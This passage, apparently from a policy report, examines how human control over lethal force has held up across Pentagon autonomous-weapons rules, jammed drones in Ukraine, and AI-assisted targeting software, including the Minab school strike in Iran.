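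Together, these definitions suggest that the gun on the crewless vessel keeps its exemption only if its operator can still stop it when the link is bad. A gun that automatically ceases fire when it loses the link would meet this condition, but one that keeps firing probably would not, unless the link returned before the gun could do "unacceptable" damage. This interpretation preserves much of the old protection, but designers now have to infer it from two glossary entries, whereas the 2012 rule stated it directly.

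The new rule on modified weapons doesn't close the gap either. It requires another senior review when an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. The destroyer's gun was exempt from review, so it has no original approval, and it is exempt again on the crewless vessel. Even a gun that had passed a senior review might not need another, because the list of changes does not mention the crew or the communications link. An official could treat removing the crew as a change in the mission or surroundings, but could also conclude that neither had changed because the gun was shooting at the same missiles in the same waters.

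The 2023 text requires the under secretary for acquisition to make sure that programmes document why an exemption applies, both before development and before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run military operations in the field, also need approval before modifying a weapon in a way that takes it out of the exempt categories. These duties would help an investigator after an accident, but they do not involve anyone from outside the programme beforehand.

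### Clarification or relaxation

Pentagon officials presented the 2023 directive as a clarification of existing policy, which is a fair description of much of it. The duty to allow human judgement stayed the same, and the drafters explained more fully which modifications need review. They also set up a working group to support the reviewers and added the department's AI principles, one of which requires people to be able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

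That description does not fit the exemption for uncrewed craft. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who studies drone warfare, pointed out that the new text made some armed robots easier to develop, and the example of the gun supports his point. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the Pentagon *relaxed* the safeguard. The gun still has to pass ordinary testing and legal review, but senior officials outside the programme no longer have to agree to it.

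Human Rights Watch applied a stricter standard to the directive. It campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons that would keep attacks under meaningful human control, and a policy that one government can rewrite or waive cannot replace binding international rules. The history of the exemption supports this criticism, because the defences of uncrewed craft needed the review in 2012 and one signature removed that requirement a decade later.

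Whether the safeguard has eroded depends on why the Pentagon exempted crewed defences. The obvious reasons, that lives were at stake and supervisors were present, do not apply to a crewless vessel far from shore. The Pentagon published the change, so officials can be asked to defend it. To count as adaptation rather than erosion, the change would also need evidence that operators ashore can stop such guns in time, and the directive contains none.

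Congress responded by asking for information, and Basumallik and colleagues list three laws that do this. The defence act for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want further notice when a waiver runs past its expected end, since an open-ended waiver could otherwise last for years unnoticed. The notices would also not cover the gun on the crewless vessel, which needs no waiver because it is exempt.

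### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that, to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

The memorandum gives the drafters competing instructions. It directs agencies to speed up the use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a two-stage senior review could easily count as a barrier. It also requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use it. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system "as needed", which is closer to a human on the loop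 than to a human in the loop. A new directive could arguably comply whether it kept, strengthened or dropped the old duty.

The memorandum also defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This property is useful when a gun designed for one ship is installed on another. But a gun can keep hitting its targets in conditions where nobody can supervise it, so robustness in this sense does not ensure human control.

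The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and no updated directive was known to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without publishing it. The 2024 law would require it to brief the defence committees about a change, but not the public, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. The 2023 version remains the latest public text, and it now has a role outside the Pentagon because a military contract for commercial AI models cites it.

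The 2012 exemptions stood for ten years while the armed forces bought more and more uncrewed craft. A yearly review would give officials regular chances to notice when a condition behind a rule had lapsed, but it would also give them a chance to loosen the rule every year. Its effect largely depends on whether reviewers look at accidents and test results or only at new capabilities, and the memorandum mentions only capabilities.

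### The Senate's attempt to write it into law

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, which would make human judgement a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the provision largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and borrows from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the provision into the main bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

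The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but attaches specific requirements to it. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. They must have enough data to monitor it and a fail-safe way to take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These reports could show whether remote operators stop their weapons in time, which none of the directive's exemptions requires anyone to check.

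Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Kelly's amendment as a way to override the president's memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. If "human involvement" means approving each shot, that description overstates what the committee's requirements would do. They call for supervision and a way to intervene, which a human on the loop can provide. They would still go further than the directive, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. A weapon like the radar-hunting Harpy might not meet them.

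A draft bill from Senator Coons's office (2026) could give "appropriate" a firmer meaning. It would have the secretary assign each system the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to the department's personnel and harm to civilians. Under the bill, removing a ship's crew would not by itself lower the required level, because nearby civilians would be in as much danger as before. In the War Powers debate, by contrast, the government treated the absence of danger to Americans as almost decisive.

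The committee also wanted a flat ban on using AI or autonomy to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. For other lethal force, the draft relies on the old phrase. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on applying such force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A court or a congressional committee could apply the nuclear ban with little argument about its meaning, but it would have to decide what "appropriate" means before applying the other ban.

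Writing the existing review into law would make it harder to abolish, but could also preserve its weak points. If Congress adopted the 2023 exemptions unchanged, the Pentagon could no longer withdraw the exemption for uncrewed craft on its own after an accident. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use it. They suggest an expiry date after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit the rules. The law would also need people to enforce it, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that these weapons work under realistic conditions, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

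The House committee's version would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year after the law takes effect to update its policy and would require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Identifying that person makes it easier to assign blame but does not ensure that they have the time, information or communications link needed to act.

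The Senate committee sent its bill to the full chamber by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite the provisions he had sought, citing its $1.15 trillion cost. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version the committee reported on 15 June, contains separate sections on autonomous weapons policy and on human oversight of the use of force. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such protections, and no final act was known to be public in early December.

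### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress worked on the rules, the Pentagon began to reorganise the forces that would have to follow them. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

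*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable for the command. The planners want to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command begin work by 1 October 2027. They describe its mission as helping the armed forces and industry "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention human judgement, but Directive 3000.09 would bind the command anyway.

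Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army, Navy and Air Force use to train people and buy equipment. Under the directive, the services generally design weapons and submit them for senior review, while combatant commanders use them within the limits of their approval. Special Operations Command, which does both, is named in the list of organisations that must submit weapons. The new command is not, because it did not exist in 2023. If it develops its own weapons, the directive's general duties will apply, but the clause requiring organisations to submit weapons for review will not clearly cover it. Adding a line to the next version of the directive would fix this.

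Combining the jobs could improve safety, because the people who buy a drone would hear quickly from the people who operate it. It would also put one commander under pressure both to field weapons fast and to report when a weapon was no longer covered by its approval. Reviewers outside the command would therefore matter more, but the exemption for uncrewed craft keeps them from reviewing some of the weapons the command is most likely to buy.

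Congress must authorise any new combatant command of this kind. The Senate bill has a section on a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. In its summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee says the section permits the creation of the command, while the Arms Control Association says it requires it. The planners wrote in their memo that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could then build much of the command under existing powers before Congress had settled the command's role or the rules for its weapons.

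## Ukraine: what happened to human control when radio links were jammed

The Pentagon's directive treats jamming as a possible failure that designers should prepare for. In Ukraine, jamming is routine along the front line. Both armies have responded by fitting small attack drones with software that can finish a strike after the pilot loses contact.

### Flying by video

Many of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry an explosive charge and blow up on their target. The pilot watches live video from a camera on the drone and steers by radio. As long as both signals get through, a pilot who sees that the truck ahead is an ambulance can fly past it. The last chance to turn away comes a few seconds before impact, because people need time to react and signals can lag. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025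 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, mentions delays of two to three seconds. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers.

A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with a stronger signal on the same frequencies. It works best at the end of the flight, when the drone is near the jammer, because a signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 8 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer is 40 times closer and its signal arrives 1,600 times as strong. Bondar writes that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that zone, when the pilot would otherwise have the best view of the target and the last chance to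 turn away. Hills and buildings can also cut the link as the drone descends.

Jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets, according to a Forbes report summarised by Euromaidan Press (*Forbes*, 2025). A Predator that loses contact flies a stored route, but a simple FPV drone usually crashes. This wastes the drone, but it also means that an attack normally ends when the pilot loses control.

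### Locking onto a target the pilot has chosen

The first response was terminal guidance, software that steers the last part of the flight. Bondar describes how it works on the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems:

1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting system.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area by video. If jamming gets heavy, the pilot can have the drone hold its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
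3. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock.
4. The software tracks that spot in the camera image and steers towards it. If the radio still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

A person still chooses the target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But locking onto the target may be the pilot's last decision. Bondar writes in the summary of her study that operators can override the autonomous functions, but later describes a drone that locks on from outside the jammer's range and "proceeds without a human in the loop". Both statements can be true, because operators can override the drone only while the radio link works.

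As the software improves, the pilot makes that last decision earlier. According to Bondar, the range at which drones can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of about a kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second, a pilot who locks on at 300 metres commits to the strike 15 seconds before impact. A pilot who locks on at one kilometre commits 50 seconds before impact, which is long enough for someone to walk 70 metres from a house to a parked car.

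The software may also lose track of the object the pilot chose. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, follows a moving shape that stands out from its background without identifying it, according to Bondar's April 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. In footage from January 2024, a more expensive Russian drone, the Lancet, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*. If the radio link is already lost, this kind of error accidentally gives the drone a new target, which the 2012 US rule on lost communications required designers to prevent.

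Other systems help choose the target. In a November 2025 Reuters report, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles and would adjust to a car he marked from two or three kilometres away. In October 2026, Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") quoted praise for software that draws a square around a target a kilometre away, which the pilot may not see at all. A pilot who approves such a square bases the decision mostly on the computer's output, as did a Patriot operator who trusted a missile symbol.

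### What the hit rates measure

In the best-known estimates, from Bondar's 2025 study, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These estimates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology, so they are probably high. They also count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, which may mean hitting any part of a tank without destroying it. The baseline is also low. Elsewhere in the study, highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30–50% of the time without the software, so their success rate would roughly double.

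Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) repeats another of Bondar's findings, that units need one or two guided drones for each target where they once needed eight or nine. This adds little independent support for the reported rise in success rates, because the two claims are nearly the same. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones for a hit, which is about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

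The 80% figure appears to be a forecast that people repeated until it was treated as a finding, though later results may have matched it. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, that most FPV units hit 30 to 50% of their targets and new pilots as few as 10%. The official predicted that AI could raise this to around 80%. By March 2025, developers were claiming 80%, but a National Guard drone commander called Michael reported mixed results from field testing. That October, a summary of an article by Kirichenko (2025) presented the rise from 30–50% to around 80% as something AI had already achieved.

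The number is at least possible. Suppose 40% of a unit's drones hit their targets and half are lost to jamming. Then 80% of the drones that get through hit, and software that prevented every jamming loss would raise the overall rate to 80%. In practice the software would save fewer drones, because long-range jammers can stop a drone before its pilot has seen a target to lock onto.

None of these figures measures an important part of human control, which is whether the pilot identified the target correctly. If a pilot mistakes a civilian car for an army vehicle and the drone destroys it, the strike counts as a hit.

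### Searching for a type of target

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian officials and experts interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) said Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick its own target there, most likely the propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded.

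A person decides where such a drone goes, what kinds of object it may attack and when to launch it, but nobody looks at the particular object before the drone attacks it. If the drone carries no radio, nobody can call it off either.

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but some of it has outside support. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that the group of about six flew without transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. The one from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so investigators could read its terrain images and the code for its target types. New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

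No single finding proves that this drone chose its own target. The computer could also run lock-on software, and a drone without an antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates. The code is the strongest evidence that the drone chose its target, but only Ukrainian investigators are known to have examined it.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. The strike is weaker evidence that the software caused the deaths, because people chose to attack a petrol station, and a pilot with a perfect video link might have killed the same three people. But Bubynets was running away when the drone came down, and no pilot could see her.

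An earlier Russian drone, the V2U, lost its radio link during 2025. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July contained mobile-network modems, but those intercepted in October and November had none, so Ukraine had no control signal to jam. Bondar's 2026 study describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. She treats this as autonomous target selection by a group. She may be right, but if those drones had modems like the ones recovered the following month, an operator could have redirected them. The later drones are better evidence of autonomy because they had no modems.

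Ukraine has tested similar weapons. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed to New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, and the account rests on the manufacturer's word. If the account is right, the people who launched the drones chose only an area, not the type of target.

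### Drones that coordinate

Coordination would let a group of drones divide up targets or replace any that the enemy shoots down. The person would then choose a task for the whole group, and one wrong classification could send several drones to the same place.

There is little evidence of this in combat. Bondar found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine in early 2025. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt had advertised swarms since 2021, but she found no sign that it had fielded any. The V2U drone comes closest. Groups of six or seven have flown in formation, scattered when air defences hit one of them, and regrouped. Bondar suggests that the drones may use their cameras to recognise one another by the distinctive markings on their wings, without radio. She says this is an inference. Even if it is correct, keeping formation requires much less than agreeing on what to attack.

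### Fibre-optic cable

Some drones avoid the problem by unrolling a thin glass fibre behind them as they fly. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so radio jammers and hills cannot block them. The pilot can watch the target until impact and steer the drone away at the last moment. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies turned to mass-producing these drones after their machine-learning systems had problems in 2024 and early 2025.

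In the terms used for earlier cases, engineers *rebuilt* the link the pilot's control depended on. They did it to hit more targets, but it also preserved human control. The rebuilt link shows that jamming did not force either side to give up the pilot's final decision.

The cable, however, takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries. Spools of 10 to 20 kilometres were common by 2025, and longer ones exist but are heavier. The Molniya-2, by comparison, can fly up to 80 kilometres. Fibre can also catch on trees, wires or rubble, and if it snaps, a drone without other guidance is lost. A shorter range keeps pilots closer to the front, where the enemy hunts them. A commander who chooses software over cable may therefore be protecting soldiers as well as extending the drone's reach.

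### Official statements and actual use

Pavlov and Hunder report that Ukraine has said a human must make any decision to strike. But Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when Bondar wrote her 2025 study, and the statement does not specify when the person must decide. A pilot who locks onto a tank has plainly decided to strike it, but it is much less clear that someone who releases a drone to look for tanks has decided to strike any particular one.

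Ukrainian leaders have also discussed moving away from that rule. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until the summer of 2026, said Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests had been reported by August. In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he described weapons that attack on their own as the next stage of military development. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, predicted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) that people would be partly or fully removed from decisions about engaging targets by 2027.

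Ukraine has kept a person's approval with little difficulty when the target is another drone. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes an interceptor that shot down a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone, with 95% of the process automated and one click from an operator. The click matters less here than for a strike on a car because a Shahed has nobody aboard, although the interceptor could still mistake a crewed aircraft for a Shahed.

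The Russian company Kronshtadt described its AI in 2021 as an aid to the operator of its large Orion drone, and Orion wreckage is consistent with that. A Lancet operator said that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Developers can also exaggerate how much their AI does. When the Lancet's maker reported hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered to the end. The V2U drones recovered without modems are better evidence than any of these statements, because nobody could have approved their targets in flight.

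By 2026, lock-on guidance was common. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone has it, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Its forces now use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, and the ministry wants such technology on every front-line drone.

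Drones that choose their own targets were still rare. Meduza reported in August 2026 that both sides used machine vision widely only after an operator picked the target. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said both sides had the capability to go further but did not use it widely, and expected that to change within 18 months. In October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped") described growing use of AI-guided drones and discussed decoys as a defence because jamming may stop working against these drones.

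### The cost of deciding earlier

With lock-on guidance, a person still makes the decision to strike, but makes it earlier. Ukraine did not change its rule that a person decides on each strike, although pilots had often lost the working radio link that let them change their minds. Jamming had already cut pilots off, so the software did not cause the whole loss of control. But it does let a drone that would previously have crashed when it lost contact complete the attack.

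Armies have long accepted weapons that nobody can recall once fired. An artillery shell may be in the air for most of a minute, about as long as a drone flies after locking on from a kilometre away. Kramer reports that some experts argue AI weapons may be safer than shells or unguided bombs, because those cannot detect what is in their path. The comparison is fair for a drone that follows a tank its pilot has just identified. It works less well for a V2U, which can fly for up to an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. A gunner usually knows roughly where a shell will land, but whoever launches a searching drone may not know what it will attack.

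The law of war requires attackers to cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot with a radio link can do this when a bus pulls up beside the target. A pilot can also accept a surrender, as happened near Bakhmut in May 2023, when a Russian soldier gestured to the camera of a Ukrainian drone and followed it to Ukrainian lines. A drone without a link could do either only if its designers had foreseen the situation and its software recognised it. So far, developers have mostly advertised how well their software recognises targets.

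Limits on time and area would reduce the risk. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour can cover 5 kilometres if its search is limited to five minutes, and the people who launch it may have recent pictures of all that ground. If it is allowed to search for an hour, it can cover 60 kilometres, and their pictures could be an hour old by the end. But a drone without a radio link cannot report what it has found, so its operators may never learn that the scene had changed.

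## Targeting software: from analysts' aid to strike planning

A drone pilot in Ukraine usually sees the target before locking onto it. Officers who plan air strikes from a headquarters often see only coordinates, a description and some images in a database entry that analysts may have compiled years earlier. Since 2017, the US military has used software to find and sort possible targets faster. Whoever approves a strike has to trust that someone has checked the entry recently, and a faster campaign leaves less time for checking.

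### From labelling video to planning strikes

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. General Joseph Votel, who then led US operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, recalled in Task & Purpose that his forces often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts.

The Pentagon started Project Maven that April to ease the shortage. Engineers trained image-recognition software to mark vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. An analyst watching the same video could judge whether a mark was right, and other people decided whether to attack anything in it. The software needed this check. Maven was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 data cited by Air Force Times.

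*Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) described a 230-page Pentagon manual on how to identify and approve targets. In US practice, after an object is found, intelligence staff vet it as a target by checking the evidence about it. The command then validates the target by checking that an attack would be lawful and useful. Lawyers and specialists in civilian harm advise the commander.

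Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, puts much of this work into one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, cutting hours or days of work to minutes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats a comparison in which 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the system, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

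If the two groups did the same work, each person in the smaller one was responsible for about 100 times as much of it. The labor saved may have been mostly chores such as copying coordinates between programs, in which case the checking of targets may not have suffered. But some of the 2,000 people presumably looked at targets too, and the comparison does not show how many.

| Stage | What the software does | Who checks | What the check relies on |
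|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, from 2017 | Marks objects in drone video | An analyst watching the same video | The analyst can see the object |
| Maven Smart System in Army units, before 2026 | Combines data and presents possible targets | A small targeting staff, then a commander | The staff can trace a target back to its evidence |
| Maven Smart System in the Iran war, 2026 | Also ranks targets and helps choose weapons | Planners, lawyers and commanders at Central Command | The evidence is up to date |

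By March 2026, every US regional command used the system. That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to give it stable funding as a "program of record", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used two targeting systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel suggests buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One described spending about 20 seconds on each name,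 mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Other writers have often repeated these numbers, as in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), but this repetition is not independent confirmation.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* adds that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues think the first reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they put more weight on how much confidence Israeli commanders required in an identification.

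The important decision would then come earlier, when a commander chooses what confidence level to accept. A lower level produces more names and more mistakes, which analysts then have to catch. If 10% of 37,000 identifications were wrong, analysts would have 3,700 mistakes to find.

A short review would also have been partly a staffing choice. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, 30 officers could finish them in 26 shifts each. A large army could have assigned that many officers, though ten minutes may still be too little to establish whether someone is a combatant.

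### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Central Command had prepared for this pace. Its former head, General Kurilla, said in remarks carried by ABC 17 News that it had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours".

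If *n* teams working in parallel review *N* targets in a day, each review can last an average of 86,400 × *n*/*N* seconds. For 1,000 targets, that is about 86 seconds per review with one team and about 29 minutes with 20 teams.

Neither figure is an estimate of what happened. Many first-day targets were probably fixed sites that analysts had studied before the war. If the same 20 teams had worked around the clock for the previous ten days, they could have spent almost five hours on each target. They would not have that long to review a missile launcher that a drone finds during the war, so an average could hide careful reviews of some targets and hasty reviews of others.

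To judge the real figure, an outsider would need to know how many qualified teams were on duty and how many targets they had reviewed in advance. The date of the last check against a recent image would matter as much as the length of the review. The number of proposed targets the reviewers rejected would also help, since a review that almost never stops a strike may be a formality. The Pentagon has published none of this, although Maven's records could presumably supply much of it.

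There are signs that the targeting process was under strain. Officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) cites former officials who said that the software had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

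Careful review would not remove every concern about scale. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer targets because they could not find or strike more. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky imagines human planners who find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Even if every target is lawful, the army using AI can destroy far more. He suggests stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes planned with such software, but leaves open whether an army without it would show more restraint.

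### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The building had once belonged to the base, but by 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school had its own website.

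The false record was therefore older than Project Maven. In March, officials familiar with a preliminary military inquiry blamed human error and said new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article in the Oman Observer. They also said that Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role for Claude, saying it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

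Old intelligence explains how the school got onto a list, but not why it stayed there. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and in 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV, citing an American report, said the note went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

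Officials had other chances to find the mistake. Three sources told CNN that staff had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut by 90% the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm (Michigan Public, 2026). Those teams helped to confirm that targets were military and to list schools and other places that forces must not strike.

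Over-reliance on AI is the most disputed explanation. According to CCTV, American officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Palantir may be describing its duties fairly, but its reply does not contradict the officials. If the staff thought the software was checking the data, and Palantir thought the staff were checking it, an outdated record could go unchecked.

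The ignored alerts complicate the account that staff trusted computers too much, because the staff who ignored them were dismissing a correct warning from a computer. Both could still be true if one group saw the alerts and another planned the strike in Maven. The planners might have taken the absence of a warning in Maven as a good sign. An inquiry could settle this by establishing who saw which alerts.

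The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Whether a person made that decision matters less than it may seem, because someone who approves a false record without comparing it with a recent image has little chance of noticing the mistake.

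A former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* described the older safeguard. Specialists add a building to the target database years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but it may not be reviewed again until a commander considers a strike. This can work when strikes are few and the second review is thorough. The military apparently kept the same process for a campaign that needed 1,000 second reviews for a single day. If the CNN account is right, staff also bypassed the alerts meant to prompt those reviews. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

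The Pentagon had not released the findings of its official inquiry by late November. It assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, the general submitted a first version in April, but Central Command held on to it. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased review that cited outdated intelligence, the staffing cuts and reliance on Maven. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, much of the evidence about causes comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame another office or the software.

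### Do people correct a machine's advice?

Many legal scholars worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Psychologists have also found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

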